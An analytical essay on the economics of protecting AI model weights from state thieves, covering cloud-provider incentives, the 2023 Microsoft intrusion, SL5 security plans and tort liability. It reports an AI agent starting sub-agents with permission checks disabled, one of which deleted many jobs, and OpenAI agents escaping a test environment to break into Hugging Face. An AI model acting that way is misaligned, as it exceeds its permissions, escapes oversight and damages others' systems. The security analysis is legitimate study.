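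Anthropic does most of these things at once. Its Claude models run on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to AlgeriaTech. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that Anthropic has promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years and pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in the Colossus data centres. SpaceX owns xAI, so any Claude model running there is in a competitor's buildings. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), citing Anthropic's share-offering filing, reports that the company also plans its own data centres.

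OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft's cloud for several years, then in 2025 signed large contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon as well. That year it also announced data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Norway, and xAI announced one in Saudi Arabia. Neither company has published a list of the models it will run at these sites. Serving a model from a foreign data centre normally means keeping a full copy there, in a building that the host government can lawfully enter and with local staff it can pressure.

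### Who controls each layer

Cloud companies call the division of duties the shared-responsibility model. In Amazon's version, Amazon handles "security of the cloud" and the customer handles "security in the cloud". When a developer rents capacity, the usual split is:

| Layer | Who controls it | Who pays | What the developer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings: guards, locks, vetting of site staff | Provider or its landlord | Provider, through its prices | Auditors' reports, perhaps a visit |
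| Hardware: servers, chips and their built-in software | Provider, relying on chipmakers | Provider, through its prices | Little, unless the chips can prove what they are running |
| Virtualisation: software that divides a machine among customers | Provider | Provider, through its prices | Auditors' reports |
| Identity: accounts, permissions and keys | Provider runs the sign-in system; developer decides who gets access | Both | Its own settings and logs, but not the provider's secret keys |
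| Application: the developer's code and the weights | Developer | Developer | Nearly everything |

The provider can't see everything either. It usually doesn't know whether a developer has given too many employees access to the weights.

The division of duties depends on the hosting arrangement. A developer that rents "bare metal", meaning whole servers without the provider's virtualisation software, has to secure the virtualisation layer itself. On a platform such as Bedrock, the provider also runs much of the application layer. A developer that runs its own data centre is responsible for everything, although it still has to trust the chipmaker.

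### Moral hazard in teams

Suppose a theft would cost a developer and its provider $5 billion each. A $60 million safeguard in the provider's building would lower the chance of theft by one percentage point. That is worth $100 million to the two companies together but only $50 million to the provider, so the provider won't install it. The developer could offer to pay $20 million, which would leave both better off. But if the developer can't tell whether the safeguard has been installed properly, the provider could take the money and do the work poorly.

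The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this kind of problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. Holmström considered a team whose members can't observe each other's efforts and who divide everything they produce among themselves. He proved that no way of dividing the output gives every member enough reason to work.

When two firms share a loss, at least one of them spends too little on preventing it. As in the Gordon–Loeb model, each firm spends until its last dollar reduces its own expected loss by one dollar. If a firm bears a share *s* of the loss, that dollar reduces the two firms' combined expected loss by 1/*s* dollars, so the firm has stopped too early unless *s* is 100%. Because the two shares add up to 100%, at most one firm can bear the full loss.

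The smooth breach function from earlier shows how much this could matter. Suppose a state makes one attempt, equally likely to come through the provider's layers or the developer's, and each firm can protect only its own layers. The initial risk is again 20%, and a theft costs the two firms a combined $10 billion and outsiders $90 billion.

| What each firm counts | Developer spends | Provider spends | Chance of theft |
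|---|---|---|---|
| Developer counts the full $10 billion, provider nothing | $216 million | $0 | 13.2% |
| Each counts half of the $10 billion | $124 million | $124 million | 8.9% |
| Each counts the full $10 billion | $216 million | $216 million | 6.3% |
| Each counts the full $100 billion | $900 million | $900 million | 2.0% |

Splitting the loss equally works better than leaving all of it with the developer, because a provider with nothing at stake adds no protection. In this example, the provider adds none until it bears more than a tenth of the firms' loss.

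Splitting control of security between two firms can also do more damage than their disregard for outsiders' losses. If the provider has nothing at stake, getting both firms to take the full $10 billion loss into account would save society about $6.6 billion in expected losses and spending. Getting them to count outsiders' losses too would save another $3 billion. A regulator that only made the developer more careful would miss most of the $6.6 billion.

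Holmström's remedy is to bring in an outsider, such as a government. If the developer bears its own $10 billion loss and the provider pays the government a $10 billion penalty, each has the full loss at stake. If the provider paid the developer instead, the payment would cover the developer's loss and remove its reason to be careful.

### The 2023 Microsoft intrusion

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the most detailed public account of a state attack on a large cloud provider. The board, a panel of US officials and private experts, examined how a group linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

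When someone signs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The intruders had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so they could forge tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work for business and government accounts too. Strong passwords did not protect the victims, because the intruders could get into accounts without them.

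Microsoft replaced its consumer signing keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped because the process had been linked to a major outage. It had no system to replace keys automatically or to alert staff when a key was old. Customers notice an outage immediately, but they had no way to see that a key was getting old. A provider that responds to what its customers can see would make the same choice, although the board attributed it to a corporate culture that gave security too low a priority.

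The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion through an alert it had written itself, using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Customers without that licence could not have run the same check.

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Google, Amazon and Oracle had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, recorded the passes it issued where possible, so that it could reject forgeries, and had automated much of its key replacement. It had rebuilt its sign-in system after a 2009 intrusion that investigators connect to the same attackers. These companies sell similar services to similar customers, so divided responsibility can't fully explain Microsoft's failures, and bad management was probably a large part of the cause.

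Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, fixed the flaw, replaced its other signing keys and improved its monitoring within weeks. In November 2023 it launched the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme, and in 2024 it tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a member of the board, writes that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to fix old weaknesses. But in January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a group the US government identifies as Russian foreign intelligence had broken into its corporate email, and it later found that the group had also reached some of its source code. The board took this breach as a sign that Microsoft had not yet made the necessary changes.

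### Contracts, audits and indemnities

A contract could solve the two-firm problem if a court could tell whose layer had failed. Each firm would pay for any theft that came through its own layers, and in the example both would spend $216 million.

The Microsoft case shows how difficult it can be to establish how a breach happened. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key and still did not know the cause nine months later, because it lacked the necessary logs. It also took six months to correct a public statement that wrongly implied it had found the cause. A developer whose weights turned up abroad might be unable to prove that they had leaked from a particular provider, and that provider would hold much of the evidence.

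Even a developer that could prove the provider was at fault might recover little. The standard terms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft generally limit the provider's liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, and they exclude lost profits. The cap therefore depends on the customer's bill rather than on the damage from a theft. Under these terms, a provider that Anthropic paid $50 million a year would owe at most $50 million for losing a model worth many billions. At SpaceX's $15 billion a year, the cap would be $15 billion, but the exclusion of lost profits could still rule out most of the claim, since a developer whose weights are copied loses mainly future profits.

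Large customers negotiate their own terms, and the security clauses in these contracts are mostly secret. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that Anthropic's two largest supply deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in the suppliers' filings only as part of larger totals.

Audits usually test whether a provider follows its stated procedures. This makes corner-cutting harder to hide but doesn't show that the procedures would stop a state attacker. The US government is an unusually powerful customer with its own approval scheme for cloud services, but it still didn't know about Microsoft's seven-year-old key. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that a federal agency check every year which protections the major providers use and publish the results, including the names of any that refuse to answer.

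Providers have reasons to be careful even without liability. SpaceX could lose $15 billion a year in revenue if a theft drove Anthropic away, and their contract lets either side leave on 90 days' notice. But a developer short of chips may be unable to switch providers, and the short notice period gives a provider less reason to build a special facility for one customer.

Owning shares in a developer also gives a cloud provider more reason to spend on security. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. In the example, a provider that owned 27% of the developer would spend $64 million on securing its layers instead of nothing. Unlike an indemnity, the shareholding would not make the developer less careful, because the developer's managers would still take the whole loss into account.

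### More providers and uneven security

Anthropic expects this problem to grow, because its attack surface (all the places where an attacker could try to get in) expands as new computing power comes online at providers whose security is not equally mature (*Risk Report*, 2026; its material on weight security is summarised in the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

One weak site can account for most of the risk. If five sites each independently have a 1% yearly chance of losing the weights, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. If one of the five has a 10% chance instead, the total is 13.5%. Unlike a group of rivals, a single developer can refuse to send its best model to the weak site. But that leaves it with less computing power, and developers are buying from so many suppliers because they are short of it.

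Some of the controls Anthropic lists are meant for rented computing capacity. Anthropic restricts where in the cloud it stores weights, makes people with powerful cloud accounts sign in again every hour, and rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations. These measures work mainly at the identity and application layers, so they would do much less against an attacker who controlled the underlying machine.

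In October, Anthropic added physical security and platform security to the goals in its safety roadmap, with a target date of July 2027. It said both matter more as it builds its own data centres and uses more bare-metal servers. In May it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but it now plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". A developer that owns its data centres no longer has the problem of incentives divided between it and a cloud provider, but it has to learn to protect the buildings itself.

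### Confidential computing

Confidential computing tries to make the provider's honesty and competence less important. Companies routinely encrypt files in storage and while sending them, but a computer normally has to decrypt data in order to use it. Anyone who controls the machine can then read the weights from its memory. With confidential computing, the chip creates a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Loading a model works roughly like this:

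1. The developer sends the provider an encrypted copy of the weights and keeps the decryption key.
2. The chip measures the software in its protected area and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The developer checks the signature and confirms that the software is the version it approved.
4. The developer sends the decryption key to the protected area, which decrypts the weights there.

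The check, called remote attestation, gives the developer direct evidence about a machine it can't visit. This reduces the hidden-effort problem in Holmström's model, though the developer must now trust the chipmaker. After the 2023 intrusion, Microsoft moved the service that signs sign-in tokens for consumer accounts onto confidential machines.

The protection is weakest against someone with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and could use them to fake the attestation that Nvidia's AI chips rely on. Chipmakers generally consider physical attacks outside the scope of these products. A state that bribed a data-centre technician could therefore be a serious threat,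 so the provider's guards and staff vetting remain important.

Confidential computing can't protect a model's weights if the developer approves software with a flaw that leaks them, or if a thief tricks the developer into releasing the key. Running the largest models with confidential computing was still a problem when Brundage wrote in early 2025.

The more than 20 leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked dividing security duties between developers and cloud providers fourth in importance among possible improvements to AI security. They ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work for a company that sells such audits, but none of the disclosed interests concerns confidential hardware.

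### Whether large providers protect weights better

A developer that avoided cloud companies might be less secure. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have guarded data centres for many years and can spread the cost of a defence over many customers. A $500 million improvement to a sign-in system might be too expensive for one developer, but a provider with a million business customers would spend only $500 per customer. A provider also learns from attacks on one customer how to protect the others. A young company would find it difficult to quickly copy the protections that the board found at Google and Amazon.

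The same scale makes providers attractive targets, since one stolen key can expose thousands of customers. Experienced providers can also fail at basic security. Thiergart says most people look to Google as a leader in security, but an engineer took more than 500 documents about its chip designs when leaving the company.

Large providers may well be better at protecting buildings, hardware and sign-in systems, while the developer knows best which of its employees need the weights, so it makes sense to divide the work that way even though doing so weakens incentives. Google DeepMind avoids much of this conflict because its parent company owns both the data centres and the models, so a theft through either hurts the same shareholders. Developers that rent have the strongest case for relying on a large provider when they can verify its work. The case is weakest at a new site whose owner has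 little experience of state attackers and little to lose.

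## How far current protection falls short of what state attackers require

Premise 4 is that developers' actual protection is below the social optimum, not merely imperfect. Evidence about that protection improved in the second half of 2026, when Anthropic described the limits of its own protection and the press reported on outside reviews of two developers. Nearly all of it concerns which attackers a developer could stop, but testing the premise also requires knowing how much it would cost to stop more of them.

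### The December ratings

Security reviews rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to a *Financial Times* report on 4 December 2026. Faisal attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter and notes that Reuters could not verify the story. A developer at SL3 should be able to keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, gave a similar rating on the record. Faisal quotes Rosen telling the newspaper that the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what China's capabilities call for.

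Anthropic objects that RAND carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The complaint is reasonable, because an outsider can't check whether copying a very large file sets off an alarm, or how quickly anyone responds. But the rating could be too high as well as too low, since Anthropic may have weaknesses that nobody has found as well as good defences that it keeps secret.

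Other public evidence is thinner. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading developers at roughly SL3, though that estimate may rely on the judgement of some of the same people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, reports that security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its workplace messaging system, through flaws in other companies' software. Reading staff messages falls far short of copying weights, but the messages could reveal research secrets and help an intruder decide whom to impersonate or bribe.

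### Anthropic's account of its own defences

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic agrees with the reviewers on the main point. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company designed its current protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic says that no leading developer, itself included, can stop such attackers. According to Faisal, the company also says it is investing heavily in becoming able to stop them.

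Anthropic's admission about itself is good evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses, especially about two months before filing to sell shares to the public. Its claim about other developers is weaker evidence, because Anthropic can't inspect their internal systems, just as RAND couldn't inspect Anthropic's, and Anthropic looks better if no other developer has done more.

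State attacks that are "out of scope" could still fail. A state that tried a stolen password would face the same defences as a criminal gang. The report lists ten, including limits on how much data can leave the network, a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, and a rule that only approved programs can run. But Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the ten without identifying which six, so readers can't tell how complete any one is.

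Anthropic expects protection to get harder because it has new computing sites to secure and because it thinks AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. It also notes that blocking other ways of copying a model makes stealing the weights more attractive. If a rival can no longer train cheaply on Claude's answers, a copy of the weights is worth more to it, which also raises the value of each additional dollar Anthropic spends on guarding them.

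One incident in the report is better evidence about investment than the ratings are. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent made an honest mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

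Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, although its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Nobody stole anything, but a sensitive system lacked an available safeguard until something went wrong. That could be mistaken underinvestment, in which a company fails to buy protection that would have served its own interest. Hindsight makes the case look stronger than it is, however, because finding that flaw beforehand among thousands of others might have been expensive, even though the fix may have been cheap.

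### What stronger protection would involve

Rosen says that improving on their current security would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could also slow model development.

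The March 2026 draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public plan for the highest security level. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, and its acknowledgements include security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse it. The plan is meant to withstand an attack equivalent to 1,000 people working for years, with skills years ahead of anything publicly known, a budget of up to $1 billion, and access and equipment that their state had built up over decades.

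Under the draft, a developer would train and use its most sensitive models on a network isolated from the outside world. Within that network, the weights would be kept in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only tested and digitally signed programs could run in an enclave, so researchers could not write and try out code next to the weights, as many do now. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights could run elsewhere on the isolated network.

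A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave would protect the weights even if every other defense failed. If the weights take up two terabytes and the link can carry 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 231 days to copy them. At roughly four bytes per token, the same link could carry the output of about 500 copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens a second. Raising the limit tenfold would allow 5,000 copies but let the thief finish in 23 days. Either limit would be far too low for a service with millions of customers, and the draft is mainly about models that a developer uses internally.

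The buildings would resemble the rooms where governments handle secret intelligence. They would have shielding to stop radio signals from escaping, double doors that admit one person at a time, and no windows or wireless devices. Only staff with the highest of five levels of vetting could enter unescorted, and two of them would have to be present at all times.

Money alone would not be enough for some of this:

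| Requirement | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Shielded buildings with controlled entrances | Money and construction time |
| AI chips that protect weights even from someone who can open the machine | Years of design work by chipmakers |
| Staff vetting that a foreign intelligence service can't defeat | Companies may lack the necessary legal powers and information |
| Reliable detection of attacks hidden in training data | An unsolved research problem |
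| Secure long-distance links between sites | Uncertain whether any encryption equipment is good enough |

If developers can't secure the long-distance links, they would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues warn that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which developers short of power and chips may want to do.

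RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet achievable therefore still looks right. Nevo, who also worked on the RAND study, writes that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of a leading model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. A developer could lock a copy of its weights in a vault, like the computer Gordon and Loeb imagined encased in concrete, but it could not use that copy.

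Nevo's proposed national sprint would address the obstacles over two to three years. Government agencies would develop better tools for checking and rewriting software, share military techniques for making hardware tamper-resistant, and help vet staff. They would first build small secure sites that run models but don't train them, then full-scale data centres only if the small sites worked. The small sites would be useful even if nobody built a large one, because a developer could move a model there after discovering how dangerous it was.

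### Whether protection will arrive in time

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to, but it doesn't ask them to adopt it now. Its draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

Models that justify such protection could come sooner. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic says it is plausible that AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, in fields including weapons development and AI itself. Thiergart and colleagues intend SL5 mainly for a developer approaching fully automated AI research.

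Anthropic's main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements across its systems by 1 July 2027. Its central logs of development work are due by January 2027. It also has two longer-term research projects, one on "provable inference" and the other a mock-up of a secure research environment.

These dates are not firm. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished one goal almost three months early, but that goal, an automated method for testing its filters against misuse, has little to do with theft. On theft, Anthropic says in the roadmap that it can't assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The company also reversed course on isolated networks between May and October.

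Automated research might make isolation less costly. A model on an isolated network can't serve customers, which is a major loss for a company that makes its money by selling access to its models. But Thiergart and colleagues expect a leading model's value to come increasingly from research inside the company. A developer that already planned to keep its best model in-house would lose no sales by isolating it, although its researchers would still work more slowly.

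### Spending and the cost of higher levels

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require tens of billions of dollars. The table compares this with some of Anthropic's finances:

| Item | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale SL5 facilities | Tens of billions of dollars | Nevo |
| Budget of one operation that SL5 should withstand | Up to $1 billion | Thiergart and colleagues |
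| Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.2 billion | AllMind |
| Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing | $15 billion a year | InterCapital |
| Anthropic's planned spending on computing | Up to $567 billion | Forlini |

If the facilities cost $30 billion, that would be nearly a year of Anthropic's revenue at its early 2026 rate, but only about 5% of its planned computing budget. Nevo has in mind government-owned sites that several developers might use, so no single company would necessarily pay for them all.

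This estimate is also hard to interpret because Nevo doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of the buildings, power and chips that any data centre needs. If a developer would have spent $24 billion on an ordinary data centre of the same size, then security adds $6 billion, which is the number to compare with the benefits.

Comparing the attacker's $1 billion with the tens of billions for defence overstates the gap, because the $1 billion covers a single operation and excludes what the state spent over decades on the tools and access that operation would use. Defences also last through many operations, and one secure site could protect several generations of models.

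Figures for what developers spend on security now would be more useful than any of these. Faisal reports Anne Neuberger's complaint that developers' spending doesn't match their warnings, but gives no number. Anthropic's roadmap has goals and dates but no budget or headcount. About 100 people work in the SL5 Task Force's technical group, but they come from across the industry and government, so we can't tell from that number how many people guard any one company's weights.

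Even if an AI company's security budget were known, comparing it with a bank's as a share of revenue would be of little use. If Anthropic spent $300 million a year on security, that would have been 6.5% of its revenue in 2025 but only 0.9% of its annualized revenue in early 2026, with the same guards and software. A bank also spends much of its security budget on preventing fraud against its customers, which has little to do with stopping a foreign state from copying one large file.

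Defence contractors are a closer match for AI companies because foreign intelligence services want their designs. But a contractor follows its government customer's security rules and can often recover the cost through its contract prices. Its spending therefore reflects what the government demands and pays for. A company selling AI to the public might reasonably spend less, or need to spend more.

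### Protection gaps and investment gaps

The ratings are good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot stop some of the attackers they are likely to face. But the ratings don't establish whether either company underinvests, meaning that it spends less on security than is socially optimal, or by how much.

Nevo's cost estimate shows how the same security rating can be consistent with either underinvestment or adequate investment. Suppose a secure facility would cut the chance of theft over its lifetime from 20% to 2%, and the security adds $6 billion to the price of an ordinary data centre. The security is worth its price only if a theft would cost society at least about $33 billion in total.

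Our earlier estimates of outsiders' losses were $1 billion at the low end and $200 billion at the high end, and the evidence ruled out neither. The developer would lose another $10 billion itself. With the low estimate, the facility reduces expected losses by $2 billion, so society is better off without it. With the high estimate, it reduces them by about $38 billion, which would justify it even if the security cost the full $30 billion. The developer's own expected losses fall by only $1.8 billion, so it refuses the facility in both cases. Its rating is SL3 either way, but it is underinvesting only if the high estimate is right.

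The scale is also too coarse to measure what a developer's security spending has achieved. A company might greatly reduce the chance of theft by closing nine of ten routes to its weights, yet stay at SL3 because a capable state could find the tenth. Another might spend a great deal to reach SL4 and gain little, because the state it was defending against could get most of what it wanted from an open-weight model.

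A developer that spends the right amount on security can begin to underinvest without cutting anything, because the social optimum rises when a theft would cause greater losses. Faisal reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threatened the encryption that protects sensitive data. A thief who obtained those discoveries could in theory read secrets that its government had already collected in encrypted form. If this doubled the total loss from a theft from $100 billion to $200 billion, the social optimum in the smooth example would rise from $1,314 million to $1,900 million.

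### Investing now in protection for later

Developers can underinvest in SL5 even if nobody can reach it yet. They can't be faulted for lacking it today, but if the necessary buildings and chips take years, they can be faulted for doing too little now to prepare.

Suppose that preparing for SL5 costs $800 million now, and that there is a 25% chance that the developer will later have a model that justifies it. Without preparation, such a model would be exposed for two extra years, which would add 20 percentage points to the chance of theft. With the usual $10 billion loss for the developer and $90 billion for outsiders, the preparation has these expected benefits:

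- For the developer: 25% × 20% × $10 billion = $500 million
- For everyone: 25% × 20% × $100 billion = $5 billion

The developer declines to prepare, although society would gain more than six times the cost. If the chance of needing SL5 were only 3%, the benefit to society would be $600 million, and declining would be right.

Apart from any externality, a developer might put off preparing because it doubts its models will become dangerous enough to need such protection, expects the government to build the facilities, or fears that new chips will make an expensive building obsolete. Today's protection gap could also result from decisions that looked sensible in 2023 or 2024, when models were less valuable and companies much smaller. Spending more now can't undo that delay, but it may shorten the time still needed to close the gap.

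Nevo argues that market forces won't close the gap, using an example of sabotage rather than theft. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in an American model to exploit in wartime, it would not affect the developer's profits in peacetime. This argument about incentives is a good reason to expect an investment gap, but it doesn't measure the gap's size.

### The missing comparison

In May 2026, Anthropic explained that it had delayed the first phase of its long-term security research by four and a half months and moved the resources to general hardening, because it expected greater safety benefits there. This decision is the closest thing to a public comparison of the benefits of different safeguards. It was a sensible way to choose between two security projects on a limited budget.

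It doesn't tell us whether the budget was large enough. Investors valued Anthropic at hundreds of billions of dollars, so it could presumably have paid for both projects. Perhaps it could not hire enough people with the right skills, in which case more money would have helped only slowly. Or perhaps it decided the delayed project was not worth the extra cost, which would be the sort of choice premise 4 is about.

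To tell these explanations apart, and to test the premise properly, an investigator would need:

- the safeguards that a developer considered and then rejected or postponed, with their prices and the research delays it expected from them
- its security budget and staff, separating work on the weights from the protection of customers' data, and the number of jobs it could not fill
- the results of realistic attacks on its systems before and after each major improvement
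- intelligence about how often states try to break in and what they are looking for
- estimates of what a theft would cost the developer and everyone else

Some of this information is available inside the companies. Anthropic, for example, shares the unredacted version of its roadmap with its full-time employees and board. Publishing a list of rejected safeguards would show a foreign intelligence service where to attack. An auditor could avoid this by reporting only whether the developer had rejected measures whose benefit to society seemed to justify their cost.

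The effect of a safeguard would be hard to estimate even with full access. Nevo suggests that the government stage quarterly mock attacks using the techniques of a real intelligence service. If such attacks succeeded 30% of the time and a new safeguard lowered this to 20%, then with 40 attacks before the change and 40 after it, the difference would be about as large as the typical random error. To be reasonably confident, an investigator would want roughly 150 attacks before the change and 150 after it, which would take 75 years at four a year.

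Mock attacks are still a good way to find weaknesses, and cheaper automated tests could supply far more results, at least for attacks on software. For bribery, tampering with suppliers and break-ins, an investigator would have to rely mostly on expert judgement. The resulting estimates would be rough, but that is enough for some decisions. A $10 million safeguard that experts think would lower the chance of theft by one to five percentage points is worth buying if a theft would cost everyone combined more than $1 billion. Whether to build a $6 billion facility is a much harder decision, and an error of a few percentage points could change it.

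## Liability and insurance for the costs of weight theft

The most direct way to correct an externality is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. If a developer had to compensate everyone hurt by a model stolen from it, it would count their losses as its own when deciding what to spend on security. Liability is therefore a natural first test of premise 5, that at least one remedy costs less than the failure it would correct. In the smooth example, a developer that was sure of paying for outsiders' $90 billion loss as well as its own $10 billion would raise its spending from $347 million to the social optimum of $1,314 million, without a regulator having to calculate that figure.

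### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law lets people sue those who wrongfully harm them. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for treating the development of advanced AI the same way.

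A well-known test of reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. The same test applies to underinvestment, so a developer that declined to spend $50 million on a safeguard expected to prevent $100 million in losses across society would be both underinvesting and negligent.

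If courts made no mistakes, strict liability and negligence would produce the same spending in the smooth example. Under strict liability, the developer bears the full $100 billion loss, so it spends $1,314 million. Suppose a court applying negligence sets that amount as the standard. Meeting it costs the developer $1,455 million, including its own expected loss from theft. Spending less would make it liable for the full loss, at an expected cost of at least $2,728 million, so it meets the standard.

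But negligence requires the court to know the right amount of security. If the court thinks $700 million is enough, the developer will spend $700 million. Courts often look at what an industry normally does, and that standard would do little to improve security if every developer were near SL3. Following industry custom is not a complete defence, though. In 1932 Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that could have warned them of a storm, although few tugboats had them.

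Strict liability doesn't require a standard of care, but the court must still measure the harm and the developer must be able to pay for it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence, partly because models also benefit people who don't pay for them. A developer that had to pay for all of the harm but received only some of the benefit might withhold useful models. This objection is weaker for weight security, because customers lose nothing from better security unless it slows research.

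Strict liability could also make people pay for insurance twice. Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many victims already have health or other insurance. If developers also insured the same injuries and passed on the cost in their prices, the extra expense could exceed the safety benefit.

### A stolen model in court

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model from a developer whose security is at about SL3. Ten months later, hackers use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The patient's family sues the developer, because foreign states are largely immune from such suits in American courts. Ramakrishnan explains that the special rules for defective products would not apply, since the developer never sold or distributed its weights. The family would have to prove negligence.

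A plaintiff must first show that the developer had a duty to protect strangers from someone who steals its weights. In the closest precedent, the widow of Robert Stevens, who died in the 2001 anthrax attacks, sued the US government and a research contractor for failing to secure the anthrax. In 2008, answering a question from a federal appeals court, the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such material must take reasonable care to keep it from being intercepted. The government later settled, so no court ruled on whether its security had been careless.

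Courts don't extend this duty to everything a thief might take. Florida Legal Blog (2010) describes a ruling that a car dealer was not liable for an accident involving a car stolen from its premises, because the theft was unforeseeable. A model that can disable a hospital is more like anthrax than like a car, and a developer that has publicly warned about state attackers can hardly argue that the theft was unforeseeable. But the duty mainly covers physical injury and property damage, so a supplier that only lost the hospital's business would probably have no claim.

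The family could point to safeguards that RAND recommended and the developer lacked to show that the developer breached its duty. The developer could reply that nobody in the industry can stop a determined state. Under Hand's test, the family would need to identify a missing safeguard that was worth its cost.

The family must also prove that the safeguard would probably have prevented the theft. In the smooth example, the developer's usual spending leaves a 4.5% chance of theft, and the socially optimal spending leaves 1.4%. So if a theft happens, there is about a 68% chance that proper care would have prevented it, which is enough. But if the developer had spent slightly more than $607 million, that chance would be below 50%, and the developer would owe nothing despite spending less than half the social optimum. A developer that expected courts to apply this rule exactly would stop at about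 $607 million.

Courts sometimes make causation easier to prove. Ramakrishnan cites a ruling by Judge Guido Calabresi that if carelessness made a particular kind of accident more likely, and such an accident then happened, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it.

The developer could also argue that the thief and the hackers are to blame. Someone else's deliberate crime can relieve a careless party of liability, but usually not when the party should have guarded against that crime. This defence is therefore weak for the theft but somewhat stronger for the attack on the hospital, especially if the hackers got the model from the thief and used it in a way nobody expected.

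The hardest part may be proving that the hackers used the stolen model. A developer keeps records of how its customers use the model, but it has none of how a thief uses a private copy. The best evidence might be secret intelligence that the government refuses to release. Even if this were proved, the developer could argue that the hackers would have succeeded with a free open-weight model, since such models have been only a few months behind.

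The effects of these obstacles multiply. Suppose that half of all thefts are discovered, that victims can then prove 40% of the time that the harm would not have happened without the stolen model, and that they win on all other issues half the time. The developer then pays an average of 10% of outsiders' losses. In the smooth example, it would spend $516 million on security, much closer to what it would spend without liability than to the social optimum.

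If a theft erases a country's lead in AI or weakens its export controls, no individual has suffered an injury that tort law recognises, so no individual can sue. The federal government can't easily sue on everyone's behalf either. In 1947 the Supreme Court refused to let the government recover even an injured soldier's medical bills and pay unless Congress passed a law allowing it. If half of the outside loss consists of such national losses, the developer in the example spends only $439 million.

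### California's suit against OpenAI

A state government can make claims that private victims can't. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, which had escaped a test environment. The case does not concern weight theft.

Bonta calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the community (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He alleges that it knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and made deceptive promises about safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from risky practices. The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles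 it out for a problem that every major developer has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

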